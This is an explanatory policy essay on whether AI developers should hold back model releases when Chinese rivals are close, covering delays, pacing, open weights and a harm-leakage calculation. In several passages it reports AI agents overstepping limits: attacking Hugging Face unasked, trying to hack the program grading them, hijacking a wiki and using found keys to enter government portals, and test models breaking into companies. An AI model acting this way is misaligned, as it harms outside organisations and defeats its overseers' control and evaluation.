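# Holding back an AI release when foreign models are nearly as good: lower risk or lost position

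## What it means to hold back a release when a foreign rival is close behind

Developers of artificial intelligence sometimes choose to delay, limit, withdraw or withhold a model (the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) that they could have released. This is called restraint. The usual reason is that the model poses some danger. It may help criminals break into computers, or it may have done things in testing that nobody told it to do. Restraint would mostly concern a developer and its public if only one country made such models, but several do, and in 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

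In the simplest case, a laboratory in country A has a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a laboratory in country B offers something almost as good, or will in six months. If the first laboratory releases its model, attackers and the people who repair software both get the better tool at once. If it waits, attackers may have only a worse tool for six months while defenders use the time for repairs. Or everyone, including attackers, may use the model from country B, and country A will have lost customers without becoming safer. Some mixture of these two outcomes is more likely than either alone, and people mostly disagree about the proportions.

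Something close to this sketch happened in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Thirty-eight days later Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for anyone to download. *Closing in on Mythos 5* (Colville) puts its score on one important hacking test only three percentage points below that of Mythos 5, a leading American model.

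### The forms of restraint, and who chooses them

The simplest form is a delayed release, in which the developer has the model but postpones the date. OpenAI itself chose to delay GPT-6.1 Astra and then to drop it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

A limited release gives a model to chosen users, often people who defend computer systems, before or instead of a public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, paused the *general* release of new advanced models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. This leaves limited releases possible. A staged launch isn't always a sign of restraint,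 though, and Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max seems to have been ordinary marketing. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) records that the Chinese internet company opened a limited preview of the model on 11 November and launched it five days later.

Withdrawing a model means taking it away from people who already use it. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for three weeks in mid-2026 because the US government hastily tried to restrict it to American citizens.

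Pacing concerns models that do not exist yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the word its current meaning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he asks developers to slow the rate at which models gain ability so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to a pause that China does not join, and would like Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included everybody.

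With the second essay, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on more capable successors. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) confuses this with a delayed release, but Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the announcement. Pacing is also much harder for outsiders to verify than a delayed release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The same post also gives some evidence that the delay is real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

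In most of these cases the decision was made by a company, which can hold back only its own model while its domestic competitors remain free to release theirs. A government can restrain every laboratory on its territory, but none abroad. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of any model that fails safety requirements. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. China may therefore soon face the question of who gains when a country restrains itself, too.

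### Open and closed weights

A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights on servers they control, so users send requests and get answers without ever having access to the weights. Models kept this way are called closed, and the company can refuse a request, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or change the safeguards overnight.

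The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights. Chinese companies often call this "open source", and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) distinguishes this from full open source, which would also include the training code and data.

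Nobody can undo an open-weight release, because copies remain in use after the developer takes down its download page. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, told GZERO Media that a user can alter the model in private or keep running an old version after the developer has found a serious flaw in it. Other companies can also sell access to the model. In July 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, charged $0.28 per million tokens (fragments of text) for one of its models, while the cheapest outside supplier charged $0.18 for the same model. If DeepSeek had shut its service then, its customers could have switched to another supplier.

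Anyone can download the largest open models, but they are too big to run on a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, so a person with a laptop would have to rent servers to run it. A criminal group or a foreign ministry can do that without much trouble.

A company that publishes its model's weights has to do all its holding back before release, because it can't correct the model later as the owner of a closed model can. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related material from the training data. By its own account, the model scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without such measures. Colville notes that the previous model had scored 33%. The filter therefore removed less than ten points, while general improvement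 in coding added far more. Outsiders have not checked the internal figures. Moonshot said its rule was to avoid publishing weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. That rule compares its model with the strongest closed models but does not account for their owners' ability to switch them off. Moonshot defends its approach by arguing that open models let many more organisations inspect and repair their own software.

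Once a foreign model's weights are public, governments have limited power to stop people from using it as a substitute. In July the White House was reportedly considering whether to put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. That would block another country's models rather than hold back American ones, and it would do little about copies already on servers in other countries. Beijing was said to be looking at limits on downloads from abroad, which could stop future models from spreading but not those already downloaded.

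Keeping weights closed can be a form of restraint, but the motive is often hard to determine. Alibaba released the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but not those of Qwen4-Max. At the launch, it stressed safety and said it had removed training data that would improve the model's attack skills. Closed weights also make Alibaba the only seller, and a company could choose them for that reason alone.

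### What a country can lose

"Losing to China", or to America, can mean losing market share, a technical lead or status. People switch between these meanings, but holding back a release may mean losing one without losing the others.

Market share is the portion of use or revenue that goes to a country's models. A delayed release or a withdrawal reduces it immediately, because customers with work to do look elsewhere. A country can lead in downloads and trail badly in revenue, because a free download earns its developer nothing directly. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, cites figures from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showing that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country.

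A country's technical lead is the time by which its best model is ahead of everyone else's. A laboratory that only delays a release can still use the model in its own research, so in principle its lead over foreign engineers may not shrink. Postponing training shortens the lead directly. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of the American lead over China, and a much larger part of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI or Google. A company that waits will probably be overtaken first by another American company, which does not change the country's position.

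In practice, a developer's lead is harder to separate from its place in the market. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back Mythos, its most powerful family of models, from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He seems to have meant a lead in what the public could see and buy.

Status is a country's standing in the eyes of others. Chinese officials clearly care about it. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, the premier, Li Qiang, presented open source as a way for all countries to share the benefits of AI, and ministers from 20 countries agreed to cooperate more closely on it. A country can seek status this way without having the best model in the world, or a profitable one. Loss of status is also the only one of these losses that restraint might turn into a gain, if other countries admire the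 country that holds back.

### Misuse and unauthorised action

People can misuse a model by getting its help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model can also act against its instructions without anyone misusing it. Amodei treats these as separate problems with separate remedies. Safeguards and testing address misuse, while control of the model depends on careful training, the ability to inspect its internal workings, and the developer's willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

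A good deal of evidence that AI models had acted without authorisation emerged in the second half of 2026, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. In July OpenAI attributed a break-in at Hugging Face to its own AI. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's model broke into a company after an outside tester mistakenly left it with internet access. Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

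The Anthropic, Meta and Google break-ins all happened during tests run by the developers' own staff, so holding back public release would not have prevented any of them. This danger depends on how a company trains and tests its models, so OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

A close foreign substitute affects the risk of misuse differently from the risk of faults in the model itself. Someone planning a cyberattack does not care who made the tool, so the substitute can cancel much of the protection against misuse gained by holding back a release. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro refused no question on safety grounds in one independent evaluation. An honest customer who switches to the foreign model takes on its faults, which may be worse or milder than the old model's. Researchers at the AI company Cohere found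 that in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, one of Alibaba's open models tried to send a line of text to a server in Beijing. Others reproduced this and thought it was more likely an accident than a deliberate back door, though they could not rule one out.

### Near parity

A substitute is near parity when it performs almost as well as the withheld model on a given task. A claim of near parity means little without a specific task and date.

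How close a rival looks depends on the task being tested. In Alibaba's own charts for Qwen4-Max, which nobody has independently verified, the model scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, against 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 48.5, about eleven points below Opus 5.5's 59.6. Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench, ahead of both.

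Alibaba announced on 16 November that Qwen4-Max had beaten Claude Fable 5.1 on coding. Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 a week earlier, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't show whether Alibaba had matched Anthropic's best model at the time.

Customers do not always need a model that matches the best one. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that people widely regard open-weight models as "good enough" for many tasks. Price also matters, and on one research firm's set of tests Kimi K3 cost $0.95 per task in July while Fable cost $2.75. For routine work, a weaker model can be a good substitute. Any argument about safety, however, depends on how close the models are on the harmful task. A foreign model may write reports nearly as well as the withheld one but be far worse at designing a pathogen, in which case holding back would lose sales but still keep a dangerous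 capability out of reach. A foreign model could also be far worse at writing reports but nearly as good at designing a pathogen.

### The position at the end of 2026

American laboratories led with closed models, and Chinese laboratories led among open-weight ones. Arena.ai, a site that ranks models, provisionally put Qwen4-Max first among Chinese models and fifth overall, behind Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). Qwen4-Max is closed, so the top Chinese model no longer fit the pattern of the summer. In December, Alibaba released the weights of a smaller related model, which has 35 billion parameters compared with Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion. Other Chinese companies kept to open weights, including Moonshot with K3.1 Pro. MiniMax launched its flagship M4 in December and plans to publish the weights, according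 to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*. In the United States, OpenAI had resumed releases with GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic had put its next general releases on hold.

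## Three views of restraint that rivals do not share

When Anthropic paused its general releases at the end of November 2026, no competitor had to do the same. People disagree about what such restraint achieves. The Trump administration and many supporters of American open-weight models think it only lets rivals gain ground. Others think it lowers risk even if no rival follows. Amodei's view is somewhere in between. He wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China.

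### The case that restraint only gives ground away

Within days, Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China, stressed the importance of staying ahead, and added that "whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes a more useful version of the reasoning from David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, who said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

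Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese developers have no duty to slow down when American ones do, and no American law can make them.
2. The American lead is so short that a pause of a few months would use up much of it.
3. People with work to do take the best model they can get, whoever made it.
4. Once they have built products and habits around a model, they tend to keep it.
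5. So a country that holds back alone loses users and perhaps its technical lead, while the dangerous capability reaches the world a little later anyway.

Some people who want more caution agree with the claim about danger in the last line. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that worries a good deal about AI, expects China to have a model as good as Claude Mythos within months, and any danger from today's best American models to arrive from China about six months later. Someone who opposes slowing can accept both forecasts and conclude that holding back an American model delays the danger by half a year, after which it comes from a company that American regulators cannot reach.

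Supporters of American open-weight models have their own version, which is probably the hardest to answer. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines, or to alter it, can't use Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, however good they are. It has to choose among open models, where Chinese laboratories already lead. An American developer that withholds its weights therefore has no lead to fall back on in this part of the market, and leaves it to Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. The White House's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, encourages open models partly because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued a year earlier that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them, and would only handicap the United States and its allies.

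There are signs of the demand these people have in mind. Kumari, citing *Fortune*, names DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens among the companies experimenting with Chinese models. Larridin, a measurement firm, found that several of those models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. But when an American company publishes its weights, Chinese laboratories can also study and build on them. This matters little if Chinese open models are already better, but a good deal if the American model is ahead on something dangerous.

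The premise that early adoption lasts seems the weakest. If customers can switch to a Chinese model within days of losing an American one, many can presumably switch back as quickly when it returns. Adoption should last longer where a company has retrained a model on its own data or a government has built a public service around it. The argument depends on users leaving quickly and returning slowly, and it isn't obvious that many would.

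Delay also postpones whatever good the technology does. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed delayed cancer cures as one of the downsides of an eighteen-month pause. Amodei feels this objection strongly, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The objection is serious, but it would apply just as much to a pause that China joined, so it doesn't show whether restraint is worse when no one follows.

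The administration has not always acted as if every month counted. Trump has kept export controls on the most advanced chips, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes him as open to selling China the H200, a powerful though not leading chip from the American company Nvidia. His officials have held off from harsher measures against chip smuggling through Southeast Asia. They also have not sanctioned Chinese companies found to have systematically copied American models through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. One practical reason, according to NDTV, is that Beijing can restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers need. This does not refute the argument against slowing, but it suggests that the White House is more willing to give up a month of lead to avoid a trade dispute with China than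 to impose a rule on American companies.

Trump refuses to slow AI development, but he does not oppose every check on developers. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a line to China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends outside evaluators across the industry.

### The case that restraint lowers risk even if nobody follows

A laboratory's own model can do damage whatever its rivals are doing. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* for the research group Forethought, lists what OpenAI's agents did over the summer besides breaking into Hugging Face. They took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, pulled data from the US Census using access keys they had found online, and got into a Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about such activity.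 The damage would have been the same whether Chinese models were equally capable or years behind.

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each run a 2% chance a year of a disastrous accident, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is just under 4%. If the American laboratory halves its own risk, the total falls to just under 3%, even if the Chinese laboratory changes nothing.

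Misuse risks do not add up in this way, because a criminal can pick whichever model works best. The argument that unilateral restraint lowers risk is therefore stronger for accidents than for misuse.

They also argue that the leader partly sets the pace for those behind. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, made the fullest case for this in December 2026. It compared the effect to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. Chinese laboratories draft when they train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, or buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after it first went on sale. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by six to seven months and would trail by about twice as much without this help.

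If that is roughly right, a delay also slows the follower. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in July. Chinese laboratories that would have learned from its answers in January have to wait until July. Meanwhile, the American laboratory can use the model for its own research, so the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. ChinaTalk says release delays would probably preserve the real gap and might even widen it.

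The gap that customers see can still shrink, because they use an older American model for those six months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Even so, ChinaTalk expects that the revenue American laboratories lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

ChinaTalk treats pacing as a separate case, in which a government might limit how much computing power laboratories use, or how far they let AI automate AI research, so that the American frontier itself advances more slowly. The United States would lose a chunk of its lead, though probably not all of it, partly because each step up in ability takes many times more computing power than the last. A laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips therefore falls back less than one might expect.

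This argument assumes that American laboratories hold back together, under a rule or an agreement. If Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google keep releasing, Chinese laboratories can still advance by following OpenAI and Google. The argument supports a national law well, and ChinaTalk uses it to argue that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. It is much weaker support for Anthropic's decision to act alone in November.

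Parrack asks whether the United States is in a position to slow down, and assumes that slowing would be safer. He defines pacing as running AI research below full speed, for instance by capping the computing power it uses, while continuing to sell and use existing models. He thinks pacing might not make research any slower over a longer period, as with a runner who paces herself. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which a steadier company might have avoided.

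This is possible, which is all he claims, but the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI's setbacks show that accidents cause delays, but not that a slower schedule would have prevented the accidents. Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the careful company, also found that Claude had broken into three organisations.

Parrack's point about theft seems stronger. A lead in AI is worth little if a foreign state can copy the model's weights overnight, and American laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined government. He cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND on this, and adds that the laboratories would probably need official help. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security, and there would be less worth stealing in the meantime. This would help even if China did not slow down, provided that security actually improved.

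His main argument is that the American advantage should be measured in computing power rather than in months of research lead. The United States is a few months ahead of China in research, but it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. It could let the research lead shrink, make its laboratories safer, and then use the extra chips to match or outpace Chinese research again. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies of its own, in offices or in defence.

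He considers several ways this could go wrong: China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The failure of export controls looks the most pressing risk, since Trump is interested in selling H200s and a country that plans to rely on its chips while it slows its research cannot also sell them.

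In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He says that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. People disagree about how far behind China is, so his argument doesn't settle whether a slowdown would weaken that position.

### Amodei's limit

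Amodei now favours slowing, but when people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compared studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what can go wrong, so he now believes an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, would greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

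Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he believes progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack did little harm, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

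*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

The first step is to put independent evaluators inside each leading company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as the company's own risk staff. The supervisors who work inside some banks are a precedent. This step doesn't slow development by itself, but it lets outsiders check later promises about speed. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, and OpenAI followed. thezvi finds that the companies have since given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

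In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some useful forms of such agreement are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is presumably the main obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Kumari explains that Anthropic's CEO would require either that each side can verify the other's compliance or that the agreement is narrow enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. He would begin with measures such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and tests for dangerous abilities before release. A shared limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement might come much later. TechRadar's *Anthropic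 CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he calls a worldwide pause "unlikely".

In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research institute GovAI, Amodei writes that until there is such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, because if they slow any more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. The Indian Express paraphrases him as saying that American companies shouldn't slow down alone at all while Chinese laboratories are free to advance, but the passage allows some slowing.

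He sets this limit because he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous in two ways. Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, which American companies are trying to avoid. If they were lucky enough to keep control, they could dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic had taken a similar line in an earlier paper with two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage.

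He argues that extra time makes AI safer, but that a Chinese lead would bring back the risk that the time had removed and add the risk of military defeat. So he thinks it is worth slowing down as long as some of the lead over China remains, and also worth widening that lead. To widen it, he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation.

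Whatever speed American laboratories choose, the most time they can gain for safety work before China draws level is the length of their lead. If they ran at half speed while Chinese laboratories kept to full speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month, so a nine-month lead would last eighteen months. In that time American laboratories would make nine months' worth of progress, which would give them nine extra months for safety work.

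Amodei wants a year or two, but he has also said that American companies are seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese laboratories kept going at full speed, his own limit would allow him a year at most. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China, a wider lead, or the drafting effect, if Chinese laboratories really do slow down when American ones do. He hopes that the controls on chips and copying will widen the lead over the next three to five years, but the swarm he fears could exist within one year.

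Amodei has another reason to think that one company's restraint matters, which he calls the "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone who joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for companies that compete for the same engineers in San Francisco, but it's harder to see how it would influence companies in Beijing. thezvi adds that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there also encourages everyone else to move faster.

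In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. China's progress still limits how much the United States could slow down under the plan. Amodei and Trump disagree less than their quarrel suggests, since both want China kept behind. Trump sees the American lead as a reason to keep moving fast, while Amodei would give up some of it to slow development.

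### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. Several had told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would extend the US lead and so make the country more comfortable with pacing. None of them could say how large the lead would have to be. She concluded from the policies they favoured that their real answer was "the larger, the better".

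If so, nobody can ever meet the condition for slowing down, because any lead could be larger. Amodei's own wording has this fault, since he wants the lead to be "as large as possible" without saying how large is enough. Qian also notes that one way to widen the gap is to speed up American AI development, including through recursive self-improvement. A country that did this to meet the condition would first have to accelerate the development it wanted to slow down.

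She thinks the worry is more psychological than factual. Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, yet people still say that China is catching up or winning. She argues that they do this by counting other Chinese strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace advanced chips. Prominent Chinese researchers have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China is said to have more data, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and laboratories in both countries train on much the same material. She judges that none of these strengths would matter much to the frontier during a slowdown.

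That seems right about the technical lead but less convincing about market share, which Qian also counts among the distractions. Someone can read the benchmarks correctly and still worry that the world's software will run on Qwen. A widening technical lead would not reassure them, because they are worried about losing market share.

The history of the argument gives her some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. According to Transformer, some people who make this argument believe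 it, while others want contracts or lighter rules. An argument can be convenient and still be correct, but people have been saying for nearly a decade that the lead is too small for regulation, even as the lead has grown and shrunk. We would expect this if the size of the lead had little to do with the conclusion.

The best reply to Qian is that Amodei's rule doesn't require a lead of any fixed size. It compares the length of a slowdown with the length of the lead, so a short slowdown needs only a modest lead. Sacks puts the lead at six to nine months, 80,000 Hours at about six and a half, and Amodei at seldom more than 6 to 12. By any of these estimates, Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than the lead, but a full-year slowdown would use up the lead unless Chinese laboratories slowed down as well. Anthropic delayed without waiting for a bigger lead, which is slight evidence that developers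 who put off restraint may still exercise it.

thezvi goes further. He endorses Amodei's answer in the November essay, that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, particularly if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier by itself.

These replies all assume that someone can measure the lead. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Chinese and American models are closer on some tasks than on others, and companies may keep the best American models internal for months before outsiders can test them. An honest estimate of the lead would therefore be a range. A cautious government would plan around the low end,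 but it would still have to name the figure in advance. A law that allowed three months of slowing whenever the measured gap exceeded six months would largely answer Qian, but a goal of "as large as possible" does not.

### A lead in what?

In *The Race to What?*, published the day after Amodei's first essay, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what a lead is. A country can be ahead in benchmark scores, cyberattack or cyberdefence, robots, factories that use AI, or engineers who know how to apply it, and it need not lead in all of them. For example, the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while China uses AI in more hospitals and cars.

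Bauschard would replace the general idea of a lead with a test of whether the difference changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could not detect or recover from, but not if its model only ranked one place higher on a leaderboard. He would also ask whether an advantage works outside the laboratory, is large enough to beat the other side's countermeasures, and would survive the next model release.

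He makes this argument most forcefully about Amodei's example of drones. Using drones in a war requires mining the materials, building the factory, training the crews and moving the machines to where the fighting is. Most of that has little to do with who has the best model, so a lead of a few months in AI would not obviously give China control of the air, and an American lead would not guarantee it to the United States.

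Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei warns in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the state well enough to win its wars. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei says that China might either lose control of AI or keep control and use it. But Bauschard is right that the two dangers call for different responses. If loss of control is the more likely danger, a China that rushed ahead would mostly endanger everyone, including itself, and a reckless American effort to stay in front would add to the risk.

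Amodei could answer Bauschard by pointing to recursive self-improvement. If AI can do most of the work of building better AI, a lead in AI research matters more than any other lead because it produces the others. A few months' advantage in research might then grow instead of disappearing with the next release. Amodei believes this process has begun, and if he is right, speaking of "the lead" as a single thing is less of a mistake.

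The strength of Bauschard's objection depends on the harm. In cyberattack, the weapon is software, so better AI becomes a better weapon almost at once. With drones, a research lead becomes a military advantage only through mines, factories and armies, which are slow to change even with good advice. The objection is therefore strong against the claim about military domination but weaker against the fear of a botnet. It also applies to Trump, who has not said what a country gains when it "wins AI".

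### The facts on which the views part

The disagreement is partly about values. Trump seems to care more about America's position than Amodei does, and no measurement will change that. But much of the disagreement would shrink if people knew more about a few facts.

The case for restraint depends partly on how close foreign models come on each task. Restraint is useless against misuse only if a foreign model can do the harmful task nearly as well. If none can, Amodei's limit leaves more room to slow down.

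The effect of withholding a model also depends on what its potential users choose instead. They might use a Chinese model, another American one, an older version of the same one, or nothing. The argument that restraint loses ground to foreign rivals holds only if a large share of these users switch to foreign models and keep using them. If most of them move to another American company, Anthropic loses users but the United States keeps its position.

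ChinaTalk's case depends on followers slowing down when the leader does, and so does any hope of getting Amodei's year or two without an agreement. If Chinese laboratories would have made most of their progress even with American laboratories holding back, each month of American restraint shortens the American lead by nearly a month.

The value of a delay also depends on how people use the time. Parrack wants them to secure the laboratories against spies, Amodei wants them to learn how to make models behave, and defenders of computer systems need time to make repairs. If nobody does any of this, the delay achieves very little, even if little was lost by waiting.

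Finally, rivals could copy the restraint, ignore it, or take it as a chance to overtake. Amodei also wants the largest possible lead, and pursuing that could provoke them too. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

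## A calculation that separates lower risk from lost position

Much of this disagreement depends on a few quantities that fit into one short calculation. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real model.

Suppose a laboratory withholds a model that people would have used U times a month. Each use would have carried an expected harm h, averaged over many harmless uses and a few very harmful ones. A share s of that use, called displacement, moves to foreign substitutes. Each use of a substitute carries k times the expected harm of a use of the withheld model, so a k of 0.2 means a fifth as much harm and a k of 1.5 means 50% more.

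If the laboratory releases the model, the expected harm is U·h a month. If it withholds the model, s·U uses go abroad and each carries a harm of k·h, which makes s·k·U·h in all. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the benefit of restraint, and the use that went abroad gives its cost:

- harm avoided = U·h·(1 − s·k)
- use ceded = s·U

The product s·k is the leakage rate, the share of the harm avoided by restraint that comes back through substitutes. Restraint lowers risk only if s·k is below 1.

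If the model would be used a million times a month, with an expected harm of 10 cents per use, releasing it would do $100,000 of expected harm a month.

| s | k | Leakage rate | Monthly harm if the laboratory withholds | Change in harm | Monthly uses ceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | $10,000 | 90% lower | 500,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 80% | $80,000 | 20% lower | 800,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 120% | $120,000 | 20% higher | 800,000 |

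In the top row, the country loses half the use but avoids nearly all the harm. In the middle row, the substitute is exactly as dangerous as the withheld model, but withholding it still reduces harm a little because a fifth of the use does not move abroad. In the bottom row, the country loses most of its users and the world becomes more dangerous.

Since s can't be more than 1, restraint can raise total harm only if k is above 1, meaning the substitute does more harm per use than the withheld model. A rival that is just as good and just as careful can reduce the benefit of restraint to zero, but not below it. People who say that holding back makes the world less safe therefore need to show that the foreign model is worse, and by how much. For total harm to rise, the substitute has to be more than twice as harmful per use if half the users move, or more than 1.25 times as harmful if 80% move.

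A substitute can easily have a k above 1 even if it is no more capable, because k depends on safeguards as well as ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing on safety grounds in one independent evaluation. It could be slightly worse at hacking than a closed American model and still do more harm per use if the American model's safeguards blocked most hackers.

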